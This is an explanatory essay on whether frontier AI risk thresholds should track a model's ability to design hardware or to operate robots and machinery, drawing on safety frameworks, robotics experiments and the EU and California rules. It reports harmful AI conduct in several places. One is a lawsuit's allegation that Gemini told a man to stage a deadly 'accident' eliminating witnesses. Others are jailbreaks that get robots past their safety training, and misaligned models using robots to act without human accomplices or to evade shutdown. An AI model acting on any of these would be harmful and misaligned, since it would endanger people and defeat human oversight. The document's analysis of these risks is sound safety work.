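# Designing Hardware and Operating It: Which Ability Should AI Risk Thresholds Track?

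## What it means to design hardware, to operate it, and to set a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which an AI developer must apply stronger safeguards to a model. Developers publish their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which also cover how they test their most capable models and respond to the results. Anthropic and OpenAI published the earliest frameworks in late 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such frameworks by December 2025. The thresholds mostly concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. None of the twelve frameworks lists robots or machinery as a separate domain.

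AI models increasingly do work with physical results. Some of this is embodied AI, which senses and acts through a body such as a robot arm, vehicle or humanoid. Some of it runs through cyber-physical systems, which are machinery controlled by networked software, such as a factory line or power grid. In a greenhouse, for example, a wheeled robot that photographs tomato leaves is embodied, while the networked vents, heaters and irrigation pumps form a cyber-physical system. A model's interface to each can be much the same. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, argues that any robot with an internet connection, and perhaps any connected device, may become a tool for a general-purpose language model without changes to the hardware.

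A threshold for such models could track the ability to design hardware, the ability to operate it, or both. Developers could instead measure the harm a model might do. Few authors have directly argued which of these a threshold should use, so readers have to infer a developer's position from the wording of its framework.

### From a goal to a working machine

Suppose a grower wants a small robot to inspect rows of tomato plants every night and catch mildew before it spreads. Getting from that idea to a working robot takes seven steps.

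| Step | In the greenhouse | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The wish turns into figures someone can check: fit a 60 cm aisle, photograph both sides of every plant, run two hours on a charge | Design |
| Design | Drawings, a circuit, a parts list and an order of assembly | Design |
| Sourcing | Choosing motors, a camera and a battery that exist and fit together | Design |
| Fabrication | Printing, cutting, soldering, bolting together | In between |
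| Control software | Code that turns "go to row four" into wheel speeds | In between |
| Operation | The robot drives the rows and steers round a hose someone left out | Operation |
| Learning from results | The wheels slip on wet concrete, and someone changes the tyres or the driving | Whichever of the two changes |

Hardware design, on this division, means turning a goal into a complete specification of a device, covering its parts, geometry, circuits and assembly. Completeness is the hard part. *How Can Large Language Models Help Humans in Design and Manufacturing?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on robot designs. GPT-4 could lay out the components of a humanoid or a snake robot as a graph, but a workshop would need a fuller specification to build either one. The model's first robot dog had only two legs. The paper concluded that designing a robot from end to end might not be feasible.

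Sourcing includes choosing parts, which belongs with design, and ordering them, which is closer to fabrication. *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026) treats component selection from fixed catalogues as a separate task. This makes sense because a motor that is slightly too weak can make an otherwise sound design fail.

Engineers have long recognised that some work, such as fabrication and coding, falls awkwardly between design and operation. The project life cycle in NASA's *Exploration Systems Engineering* runs from concept studies through preliminary design to "final design and fabrication", then to assembly, test and launch, and finally to operations. NASA describes final design and fabrication as the phase in which a team completes the design, makes the hardware and writes the software. This places fabrication and coding nearer to design than to operation, but it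 is a convention for managing projects and does not settle which ability a model shows when it writes the code.

*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) had AI coding agents design robots and write the programs that controlled them. Each agent was given an obstacle course and a stock of about 3,000 real parts of 132 types, plus the option of one custom 3D-printed part. It had to submit a list of placed parts with their connections and a program setting each motor's speed at each moment. It tested both in a physics simulator. People then hand-built every design that passed, 135 robots in all, and ran each on a physical copy of the course with the program unchanged. When a robot failed on the easier courses, the agent received the video, judged whether the fault lay in the design, the simulator or the build, and tried again. One robot on spoked wheels crossed a set of bumps in simulation,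 but its wheels spun against a ridge on the physical course. The agent lowered the friction in its simulator until the simulated robot failed in the same way, then redesigned the robot around wheel-legs with a worm drive, and the new version crossed.

This is a closed loop of designing, building, testing and redesigning from measurements, with people doing the building. Nehme and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap as the probability that a design fails on the real course after passing in simulation. Of the designs that passed in simulation, 66% also passed on the real course, so the gap was about a third.

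The agents in that experiment wrote control software but never operated anything. Their programs ran the motors on a fixed timetable, with no sensing during the run. In other experiments, operating the robot consists mostly of writing its control program. Writing control software can therefore count as either design or operation, and researchers who study "co-design", the joint development of body and controller, do not try to separate the two.

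### Who designs and who drives

With the chain laid out, the greenhouse robot can come about in four ways.

**An AI designs the robot and a person drives it.** The grower describes the job, a model returns drawings and a parts list, a local workshop builds the robot, and the grower steers it with a handheld controller. *Can Large Language Models design a Robot?* (Stella, 2023) describes a related early case, in which a person and a language model started from the application and worked out technical specifications for a tomato-harvesting gripper in conversation, and people then implemented the design. The model's contribution was modest, and *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025), a survey, describes it as high-level conceptual guidance and partial specifications.

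**A person designs the robot and AI operates it.** The grower buys a finished robot, and a model connects to its camera and motors and drives it down the rows. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) tested something close to this with a commercial four-legged robot. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 worked out on its own how to connect to the sensors, wrote a program to move the robot and detected a beach ball, but it could not control the robot precisely enough to bring the ball back.

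**AI both designs the robot and operates it.** *Words to World* (2026) describes a small-scale version, in which a language model receives a functional objective and an inventory of LEGO parts, but no reference design. The model chooses a structure and builds it by directing robot arms, checking the result after each movement and revising either the placement or the whole design. Strictly, the model designs the LEGO structure but operates arms that someone else made. But a model that can do this can also handle fabrication, the step that otherwise requires a person.

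**AI neither designs nor operates the hardware.** The grower buys the robot and drives it, and a model perhaps sorts the photographs afterwards. This case would count toward neither a design threshold nor an operation threshold, but it still matters because it is the baseline for measuring what a model adds.

### How a threshold works

Setting a threshold begins with a threat model, which describes how an AI model could contribute to severe harm, including who is involved, what they are trying to do, and which steps they cannot manage without help. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes analysts starting either from a catastrophe and asking how AI might enable it, or from an ability and asking what it might lead to.

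Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) derives levels of ability from threat models. It identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and defines a "critical capability level" as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to follow one. If a path requires a machine, that set includes the ability to operate it but not to design it when anyone can buy the machine, and both abilities when nobody sells it.

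The next step is to test models against the threshold. Finding out months after release that a model has crossed it would be of little use, so Google DeepMind (2024) proposed "early warning evaluations", run often enough to give notice before a model reaches the level. The current version adds an alert threshold below the critical level, which should go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The distance between the two is a safety buffer, and the company may test more often or move the alert if progress speeds up. As a harmless example, suppose the critical level is "designs a working inspection robot from a one-page brief, without an engineer". The alert might then go off when a model can design the chassis alone, or the whole robot with an engineer correcting it twice.

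The tests vary in cost. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes relative assessments, which compare a new model's scores with those of an older model already judged safe; bottleneck assessments, which test for one ability whose absence experts think is holding people back; and threat simulations, in which people attempt a long part of a scenario with and without the model. The value of a bottleneck assessment depends on choosing the right bottleneck. For example, a test of circuit design reveals little about danger if the people in the threat model would buy the robot instead of designing it.

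The last element is safeguards. When a model sets off an alert, Google DeepMind analyses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response. This usually includes tighter security around the model's weights (the files that would let a thief run it) and measures against misuse, such as safety training and monitoring. The company then assesses the remaining risk. Many frameworks have this second stage. Crossing a capability threshold obliges the developer to show that the safeguards are good enough, but does not by itself forbid a release.

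### Why developers measure ability

Developers care about harm and use ability as a stand-in for it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls model capabilities an "imperfect proxy for risk" that is easier to evaluate than risk itself. Risk is hard to evaluate mostly because there is too little data. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have records of flights and understand well how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that frontier AI has no such history and may fail in ways nobody has seen. Computing power used in training is far easier to measure, but it tracks danger poorly because better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed to produce a capable model. Ability is easier to measure than risk and tracks danger better than computing power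 does, and regulators have settled on much the same compromise. According to METR, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to define their risk tiers in terms of model capabilities and allows them to add risk estimates.

The proxy covers only the model. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that isolated tests ignore outside obstacles such as restricted materials and specialised facilities. This is a large omission for hardware, because someone still needs parts, tools and patience to build from a flawless set of drawings, and a model that can control a robot arm perfectly still needs access to one.

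### Helping a person and acting alone

Saying that a model can do a task may mean that it can help someone do it or that it can do it on its own. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates models that increase what malicious actors can do from models that carry out attacks autonomously, and OpenAI's framework also covers both kinds of ability. Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model's help than without it. If 30 novices in 100 can get a greenhouse robot running by themselves and 50 in 100 can with a model's help, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Uplift depends on who is using the model, since an experienced roboticist might gain nothing from it. It also depends on what the comparison group may use, and developers disagree on whether to fix that baseline at some past year or let it rise as other companies release better tools.

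Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured AI uplift in operating hardware. Eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, were randomly split into two teams of four that each tried to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team had access to Claude, and that team took about half as long on the tasks that both teams completed. Two teams are a tiny sample, and the participants used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed the other team more than it would have slowed people who had never relied on it.

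In the follow-up, Ilie and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 needed under ten minutes to do four tasks that had taken the unaided team 361 minutes and the aided team 181. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. The earlier model, Opus 4.1, could not do the work alone. Anthropic had predicted this progression after the first round, writing that "uplift often precedes autonomy". Results from one robot and one company's models can't establish a general rule, but they give a reason to treat measured uplift as an early warning of autonomous ability. For operating hardware, the warning time in this case was less than a year.

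### One model, two verdicts

Designing hardware and operating it differ most plainly in how much time they allow. A designer can run a simulation, look at the failure and think again, but an operator has to correct a falling robot before it hits the ground. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimated that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while the language models they tested could issue only one every few seconds. A model too slow to balance the robot might still design its legs well.

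Whether a model appears able to operate a machine also depends on the control interface, the level at which the model commands it. Berman and colleagues had models set motor torques directly, write controller code, train a controller, or give simple instructions to a robot policy, a separate trained network that turns such instructions into coordinated movement. The same model could look weak when setting torques and competent when instructing a policy. So a developer who tests only torque control may conclude that a model cannot operate a humanoid, when a customer could get it to do so with a ready-made policy.

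Conversely, a model could just as well be able to operate any robot on the market but unable to specify a new one. Such a model would need stronger safeguards under a disjunctive threshold, which a model crosses when either ability reaches its level. Under a conjunctive threshold, which requires both abilities, it would not need them until it learned to design. Anthropic made the same distinction at the end of its first robot-dog study, where it separated controlling existing hardware from designing, building and improving new hardware.

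## The case for tracking the ability to design

This section reconstructs the case for a threshold on hardware design from what Anthropic has written about automated research and from the fact that drawings and files can be copied once they exist.

### Copying a design costs nothing

Suppose a model writes a complete specification for the greenhouse robot, which an engineer would have charged $50,000 to write, and a workshop charges $2,000 to build each robot. The first grower saves the engineer's fee. She can then send the files to a thousand other growers, none of whom could have chosen a motor, and each of them can get a robot for $2,000. This is good news when the robot is harmless, but if the files described a dangerous device, a shortage of designers would no longer limit how many groups could have one.

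A design is also hard to take back. If a model on a developer's servers is operating a machine for a user, the developer can stop it by closing the user's account, but that doesn't remove drawings the user has already downloaded. Safeguards against dangerous designs therefore have to work before the model answers, and a threshold on design ability would show the developer when it needs them.

People can copy a robot policy as freely as a drawing, because both are files. They can also copy an entire model if its developer publishes the weights. Ease of copying therefore distinguishes design from operation only when running the machine requires continuing access to a model that someone else controls.

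The argument also assumes that people who have the design file can build the hardware without further help. Anthropic considers a similar question about biological weapons in its February 2026 Risk Report. It expects that a non-expert would need "substantial and persistent guidance", meaning dozens of queries over weeks or months, but it isn't sure, and says someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone. If building hardware also takes months of questions, a copied design is much less useful to its recipients, and the developer has many chances to notice them. Hardware may require less guidance than biology, because a complete specification includes the order of assembly and workshops sell fabrication as a service. But nobody seems to have tested how far a stranger can get with a model's drawings without access to the model.

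Copying matters most where people lack knowledge rather than materials. Anthropic concentrates on chemical and biological weapons for this reason. Knowledge can greatly speed up their development, whereas limited access to materials does more to hold back radiological and nuclear weapons. The same reasoning would support a design threshold for machines that need rare expertise and ordinary parts, but would give little reason for one where the parts are scarce.

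### Evaluators can test designs on a computer

An evaluator can test whether a model can design hardware by sending it a brief and examining the files it returns. Software can check whether the parts fit together, whether the circuit obeys its design rules and whether a robot gets over an obstacle in simulation. None of this needs a workshop, so a developer could run hundreds of these tests on each version of a model during training. Tests on real machines require the machines themselves and people to watch and repair them.

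Evaluators can also simulate operation, so the advantage of testing design is one of degree. A design is a file even outside a test, so the evaluator can inspect the model's actual output and has to simulate only the device's performance. A test of operation in simulation has to reproduce the machine, its surroundings and the sensor readings.

Cheap tests make designs look better than they are. In Nehme and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the robots that passed in simulation failed on the real course. Grading plans on paper can mislead in the same way. Anthropic ran a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some also with Claude Opus 4, its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the assisted plans an average of 63% and the others 25%, an uplift of about 2.5 times, close to Anthropic's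 threshold of 2.8. Yet every participant made critical errors, which shows that a model can greatly improve a plan's score without producing a plan that works.

Tests that overstate an AI's ability to design hardware may be tolerable for a threshold, since they trigger safeguards too early rather than too late. Because design comes before fabrication and operation, a design test could also give a warning before anyone has built a new device, though it would give none for a device already on sale.

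### Faster research and the balance of power

Copying and cheap testing matter mainly for misuse by small groups. Anthropic worries more about states. Its February report describes a future in which AI could do most or all of the research in areas "from robotics to energy to cyberwarfare to AI R&D itself". An authoritarian government with a self-reinforcing lead in AI might use that lead to get ahead in other technologies, and then to make unexpected gains in military and surveillance power. AI systems with dangerous goals might also use the new technology.

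Anthropic thinks the stakes here could be a multiple of those in any other threat it covers, but its staff have no consensus on how likely the threat is. The report describes effects of this size only as "at least plausible" once AI can automate nearly everything people do to advance research in these fields.

Manufacturing could widen a lead in research. The research organisation Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for a rapid expansion of manufacturing by AI and robots. Factories already make the machines that fill other factories, but people design, install and run them, and the supply of trained people grows slowly. If AI did the designing and robots did the physical work, a country could put its output into more robots and factories. The limit on growth would then be how long the whole stock of machinery takes to copy itself.

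Small changes in that doubling time matter a great deal. Industrial capacity that doubles every *T* years grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* years. Over a decade, it grows fourfold if *T* is five years and about a thousandfold if *T* is one year. A shorter doubling time also magnifies a head start. A country one year ahead of its rival has about 15% more capacity when both double every five years, and twice as much when both double every year. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. A real expansion would run into shortages of ore, electricity and land, and would probably cause conflict with neighbours.

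Better designs would shorten the doubling time, because a robot that takes less labour and material to make is quicker to copy. But the full expansion also needs robots that can do the factory work, so it is as much a reason to track operation as to track design. A threshold on design alone would best fit an earlier stage, when AI designs the machines and directs people who build and run them.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

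Among the developers' policies, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from April, comes closest to a threshold on design. One of its capability thresholds, "Automated R&D in key domains", covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power. Robotics is one of several examples the policy gives of such fields, along with energy, weapons development and AI itself.

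Reading this as a threshold on hardware design takes some interpretation, because robotics research includes both designing robots and training the policies that operate them. The threshold is also very high. A model that could design a dangerous gadget for an amateur would still be far from able to replace a large team of leading researchers, so the row is relevant to the balance of power but mostly not to the copying argument.

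Anthropic recommends that a developer at this row's level make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Since the rewrite of February 2026, however, these safeguards have been recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic lists its own plans separately and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

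The row names four fields, but Anthropic's evaluations cover only AI research "for now". Anthropic reasons that this field probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess than the others. It adds that automated AI research could by itself speed up AI progress so much that all the other threats would develop very quickly.

Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. "Dramatically" means that one year brings as much progress as two years would otherwise. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to using 9 times as much computing power, two years' progress is equivalent to using 81 times as much.

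Anthropic has revised the policy three times since April without changing its approach to hardware. Version 3.3, from May, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and the rules for reporting on individual models, according to Anthropic's log of changes (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, changed the test for acceleration. Progress must now be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help and twice as fast as the highest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. If AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, the threshold is not met. Robotics is still among the examples, and the evaluations still cover only AI research.

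The Risk Reports add little about robots. The February report names robotics as a key domain, but its evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 consists of software engineering problems, AI research tasks, a survey of 16 staff and a measure of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, none of which concerns hardware. Anthropic says it treats AI research as an "early proxy" for research in general. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the July revision under the heading "Updated threshold for automation of AI R&D", with no mention of the other domains.

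Whether the proxy is sound matters a good deal for hardware. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the proxy is probably sound, but objected that Anthropic had assumed this without argument. METR wanted evidence comparing fields, such as trials of how much AI helps experts in each, or benchmark scores alone in fields where models are still very weak. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but relied on evidence from outside the report.

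Even a sound proxy can only rule an ability out. Suppose models will automate AI research before robotics research. Then a model that cannot automate AI research cannot automate robotics research either, and Anthropic can rule out both with one set of tests. But once a model can automate AI research, those tests don't show whether it can also do the work of a robotics laboratory.

Anthropic is now close to that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it declared the threshold met.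 In its amended share prospectus, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

Anthropic could fairly reply that a robotics test would now change little. The safeguards apply to the whole row, so they are required once models meet the threshold through AI research, whatever those models can do with hardware. This is a good answer for a company whose models are strongest at software, but it would be a poor one for a developer whose models were excellent at engineering and mediocre at AI research, because tests of AI research would never trigger the safeguards.

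Anthropic has also shown that tests outside AI research are feasible. Its Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous abilities, built evaluations with simulated tasks in intelligence and weapons development, and found that models are making consistent progress on them. Anthropic's proposals for regulation give hardware less weight, listing automated research in key domains as a risk only where it could accelerate or amplify biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Under that wording, faster research into conventional weapons would count only if it contributed to one of those dangers.

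### What gets lost between the drawing and the object

The main objection to a design threshold is that design is not what makes hardware difficult. Keil (2026) argues this in *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, an essay published by a16z, a venture capital firm with a commercial interest in technology companies. Keil expects AI to surpass human hardware engineers soon, "perhaps *very* soon", but thinks the engineers will still have a lot more work to do after that. This is because information is lost when a digital design is turned into a physical object, and again when someone measures the object and feeds the results back into a computer.

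Keil ranks the difficulties like university courses. At the 101 level, a builder uses off-the-shelf parts, which have to be compatible, in stock and in the right place. He retells a story from 2006, when SpaceX had to delay an engine test on a Pacific island because the nearest stock of a capacitor it needed was about 6,000 miles away.

The 201 level adds custom parts. After an engineer draws a metal bracket, a machinist has to turn the drawing into instructions for a cutting machine and choose the block of metal, the clamping method, the tools and the order of the cuts. Two machinists may choose differently and produce slightly different brackets.

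At the 301 level these parts go into a larger assembly, where small errors add up. If ten parts sit in a row, each within 0.1 mm of its drawn length, the row is 1 mm too long in the worst case. If the errors are independent they partly cancel, and the usual estimate is 0.1 × √10, or about 0.3 mm. But Keil points out that the errors are often correlated, for instance when one badly adjusted machine cuts all ten parts, and then the total moves back towards 1 mm. An assembly can therefore fail to fit even when every part matches its drawing. The 401 level adds outside vendors, who supply materials or complicated assemblies that the builder can't make.

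Keil's evidence is mostly anecdotal. Besides the capacitor, he describes his first drone, which took him eight months and caught fire along the way, and a test in which he asked three leading models to help him build a desk lamp. He concluded that the models were not quite ready for serious hardware engineering. Still, engineers would recognise all of the difficulties he describes.

How much the difficulties of building hardware count against a design threshold depends on who is building. A lone amateur working from a model's drawings may well spend eight months on a device that ends up catching fire. A funded group can hire a machinist and pay a contract manufacturer to assemble the parts and measure what went wrong, much as people did the building for the agents in Nehme and colleagues' experiment. The objection is therefore much stronger for AI that produces hardware on its own than for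 AI that helps a capable group. Even AI acting alone might overcome some of these difficulties, since a model with a bank account and an email address could place orders with the same manufacturers.

Outside vendors are still an obstacle because they can refuse an order or report it. Export rules and alert suppliers provide this protection however good the model's drawings are, but it is weakest for devices made of common parts.

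Keil's ordering also gives some support to a threshold based on design ability, though he would presumably doubt such a threshold. If AI masters design before fabrication, design ability is an early sign of fabrication ability and would make a sensible alert threshold. Using it as the critical level would often impose strong safeguards on models whose designs nobody could yet build.

A developer can deal with much of this by specifying the builders in the threshold, as Anthropic has done for new chemical and biological weapons. In April that threshold covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert support. In the July version, the test is whether a model could take the place of scarce expertise. Anthropic imagines a programme with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates, and asks whether the model would let it do, from design through to deployment,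 what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The programme is assumed to have money and competent staff already, so the threshold measures only what the model adds. A hardware threshold could test whether a funded team of ordinary engineers, with a workshop and the usual suppliers, could use the model to produce a device that would otherwise need one of a handful of experts.

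## The case for tracking the ability to operate

A design for a dangerous machine does no physical harm until someone builds the machine and uses it. A threshold on operation would track whether an AI model can take the harmful action itself. Since 2025, several research groups have argued that work on AI safety neglects this ability. They ask for research, testing and certification, but none of them proposes a capability threshold for frontier models, so readers must infer the argument for one from the dangers these groups describe.

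### Machines anyone can buy

A grower who wants a robot to inspect her tomatoes can order one, and a model then only needs to be able to operate it. The same is true for someone who buys a robot to cause harm. A threshold on the ability to design robots would give no warning in either case.

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that the immediate risk of deliberate physical harm comes from products already on sale, such as AI-controlled four-legged robots and driving assistants. Because these systems contain language models, a user can "jailbreak" them by wording a request so that it gets past the safety training. Perlo and colleagues are less immediately concerned about fully autonomous military robots, because armies do not yet use them widely.

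The supply of machines is also growing. According to the Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), companies have raised more than $18.7 billion to build robot foundation models, general-purpose robot policies that take instructions such as "unload the truck". At least two companies have promised to deliver robots to homes in 2026.

A model that can operate machines could let one person run many more of them at once. A farm needs 200 drivers to run 200 tractors at the same time, but if a model can drive a tractor, 200 copies of it can drive the whole fleet under one supervisor. A useful threshold would therefore measure how many machines one person can direct with a model's help, and how much training that person needs. Testing only whether the model can fly a drone would be much less informative, because people can already fly drones with a handheld controller.

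### Acting without an accomplice

The number of drivers also matters because each extra driver might refuse. Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking, who launched the Physical AI Safety Institute, argue that an AI system with a harmful goal often has to persuade a person to act for it. They call this the human bottleneck, and they expect robots to remove it. A language model with the goal of deploying a weapon would have to persuade people to do key parts of the job, whereas a sufficiently capable robot could do the physical work itself.

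The institute's example comes from a lawsuit. Google's Gemini allegedly gave a man the address of a storage unit at Miami International Airport and told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would eliminate a truck, its digital records and the witnesses. The truck never came, and he gave up and went home. The institute argues that the human bottleneck would not have held back a robot, but the truck's absence would have stopped a robot too. The institute also cautions that the behaviour arose in a long conversation with one user, and it knows of no evidence that current language models pursue such goals "in a vacuum".

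The general argument holds even though the example is weak, because accomplices do refuse, lose their nerve and talk to the police. In a 2026 essay launching the research organisation Convergent Robotics, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson apply the argument to governments. A coup needs soldiers who will go along with it. If machines did enough of the soldiers' work, the number of people who had to agree could fall from thousands to a few at the top.

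Alt and colleagues define physical AI as "AI that directly acts in the physical world" and explicitly exclude systems that act through human intermediaries. Their definition therefore excludes a model that designs a device for people to build and use. That is a reasonable boundary for a research field, but it doesn't show that design is less dangerous than operation. Even if harm requires an action, a person could take it. When someone is ready to act and lacks only the device, the model's contribution is the design. The case for tracking operation is strongest where willing people are scarce, either because the plan needs many of them or because the AI system is pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.

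A misaligned model can't yet easily use robots to avoid relying on people because, as the institute concedes, frontier AI systems would currently find it easier to get humans to do things than to control a robot to do them. The institute expects this to change soon, as investment and data from deployed robots improve dexterity. A threshold exists to prepare for such a change, so the concession bears more on when the threshold would matter than on whether to have one.

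The order in which abilities arrive matters more. The institute thinks that robot models with robust manipulation could come before AI that can advance robotics research on its own. A threshold on automated research might then give no warning of them. If automated research comes first, the developer will already have strong safeguards when its models learn to operate robots. Anthropic seems to be in this position, since it declared its threshold for automated research met in November. But this order doesn't help with a company that trains only robot models and has no threshold for automated research.

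### Stopping a machine that is running

Drawings are harder to take back than access to a model on a developer's servers, but the difference is smaller when the model runs inside a robot. The Physical AI Safety Institute points out that robot makers have strong reasons to put the computer on board, since a lost connection or a slow reply could leave the robot stranded in the middle of a movement. Autonomous vehicles already plan and drive using onboard computers for this reason. An onboard model is also easier for the robot's owner to alter, including by further training that removes its safeguards.

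Alt and colleagues add that shutting down a fleet could require sending people to warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would allow a remote shutdown, but it would also give attackers a way in and raise privacy problems.

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that many robot foundation models are too large to run fully on the device and depend on cloud servers. A developer could cut off these robots' access to the servers, but an attacker could also intercept their sensor data or send them false commands. The developer's power to intervene therefore varies by product and is weakest for robots that work offline.

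Even a quick shutdown can come too late. Sinha and colleagues contrast attacks on ordinary AI models, which typically produce harmful content, with attacks on robots, which can cause injuries and damage. Harmful text usually has its effect through a reader, who may ignore it, whereas a robot's movement has its effect at once. Some harm is also hard to recognise as it happens. Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot handing a knife to a toddler, a gentle movement that wouldn't trigger a collision sensor.

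This is an argument for putting safeguards in place before a capable model gets access to machinery, which is the purpose of a threshold. The institute strengthens the argument by giving architectural and experimental reasons to doubt that the safeguards developers already train into language models work as well in robots.

### What the law counts

When legislators have named AI abilities involving machinery in general, they have mostly named the ability to operate it. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out voluntary commitments that developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. The fourteen kinds of model capability it lists as potential sources of systemic risk include "capabilities to control physical systems" and the use of tools, including "interacting with hardware or software that is not part of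 the model itself". It separately lists circumstances that could make a model more dangerous, including access to "physical systems including critical infrastructure".

No item on the capability list mentions designing hardware. The closest item covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and extends to "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities". Similarly, Recital 110 of the AI Act, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to "the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" and mentions design only in connection with weapons.

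When looking for risks, a developer who signs the Code must consider whether its model can control physical systems, but it need not set a threshold for that ability. The Code specifies only four risks that every developer must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Control of machinery could contribute to any of the first three. A developer could also identify it as a further risk, since the Code gives major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure as examples.

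California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk". The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

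- given "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engaged in "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

For ordinary machinery, the definition depends on what a system itself does. A model that drives a vehicle into a crowd without supervision fits the clause on conduct. A model that designs a conventional weapon for someone else to build fits neither clause, because it has not attacked anyone and the clause on assistance covers only the four named kinds of weapon.

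SB 53's clause on conduct covers only what a system does without human supervision. If someone jailbroke a fleet of robots, ordered an attack and watched over it, the clause would not apply on a plain reading, because a human supervised the attack. Yet the model would have let one person do the work of hundreds. A threshold copied from SB 53 would track autonomous operation but miss how much a model helps people operate hardware, which matters most for misuse.

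Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York has adopted the same definition in a law that takes effect in January 2027. Both the European and the Californian rules focus on the largest models. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting of the European chapter said they assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. A start-up that trains a smaller model just for robots could produce the world's most skilled operator of machinery and fall outside both sets of rules.

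### Can machines cause a catastrophe?

A household robot that goes wrong might injure someone or burn down a house. That is serious for the family and for product-safety regulators, but frontier safety frameworks deal with catastrophes, and one robot is very unlikely to hurt more than 50 people. Robots are also limited by their batteries, onboard computers and range of motion. Perlo and colleagues accept that these constraints reduce the risk for now and give designers time. A sceptic could conclude that the ability to operate machinery should be handled through ordinary safety measures, such as brakes and guard rails, and that developers should reserve their thresholds for biology and cyberattacks.

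Advocates reply that robots of the same kind share software. The Physical AI Safety Institute warns that, as fleets grow, "a single compromised model or update channel" affects many machines at once. If a bad update reaches *N* robots and each has probability *p* of seriously injuring someone, the expected number of people injured is *N* × *p*. With 10,000 robots, the total passes 50 if more than one robot in 200 injures someone. Whether a court would treat injuries in thousands of separate homes as a "single incident" is unclear, because SB 53 doesn't define the term.

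Today's robot models would struggle to carry out anything elaborate. The institute reports success rates of about 80% to 90% on tasks in controlled benchmarks. A plan that needs ten such tasks in a row, with no retries, would succeed about 35% of the time if each task succeeds 90% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and about 11% of the time if each succeeds 80% of the time. Real robots can often retry a task, which raises these rates, but they also face conditions that no benchmark includes, which lowers them.

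The same unreliability keeps the fleets small. The institute expects customers not to accept robots that fail so often, so makers will have to fix ordinary failures before they can sell in large numbers. If that is right, large fleets and competent models will arrive at roughly the same time. Waiting for large fleets before setting a threshold would then be a mistake, and the small scale of harm today would be weak evidence of how much harm to expect when the threshold mattered.

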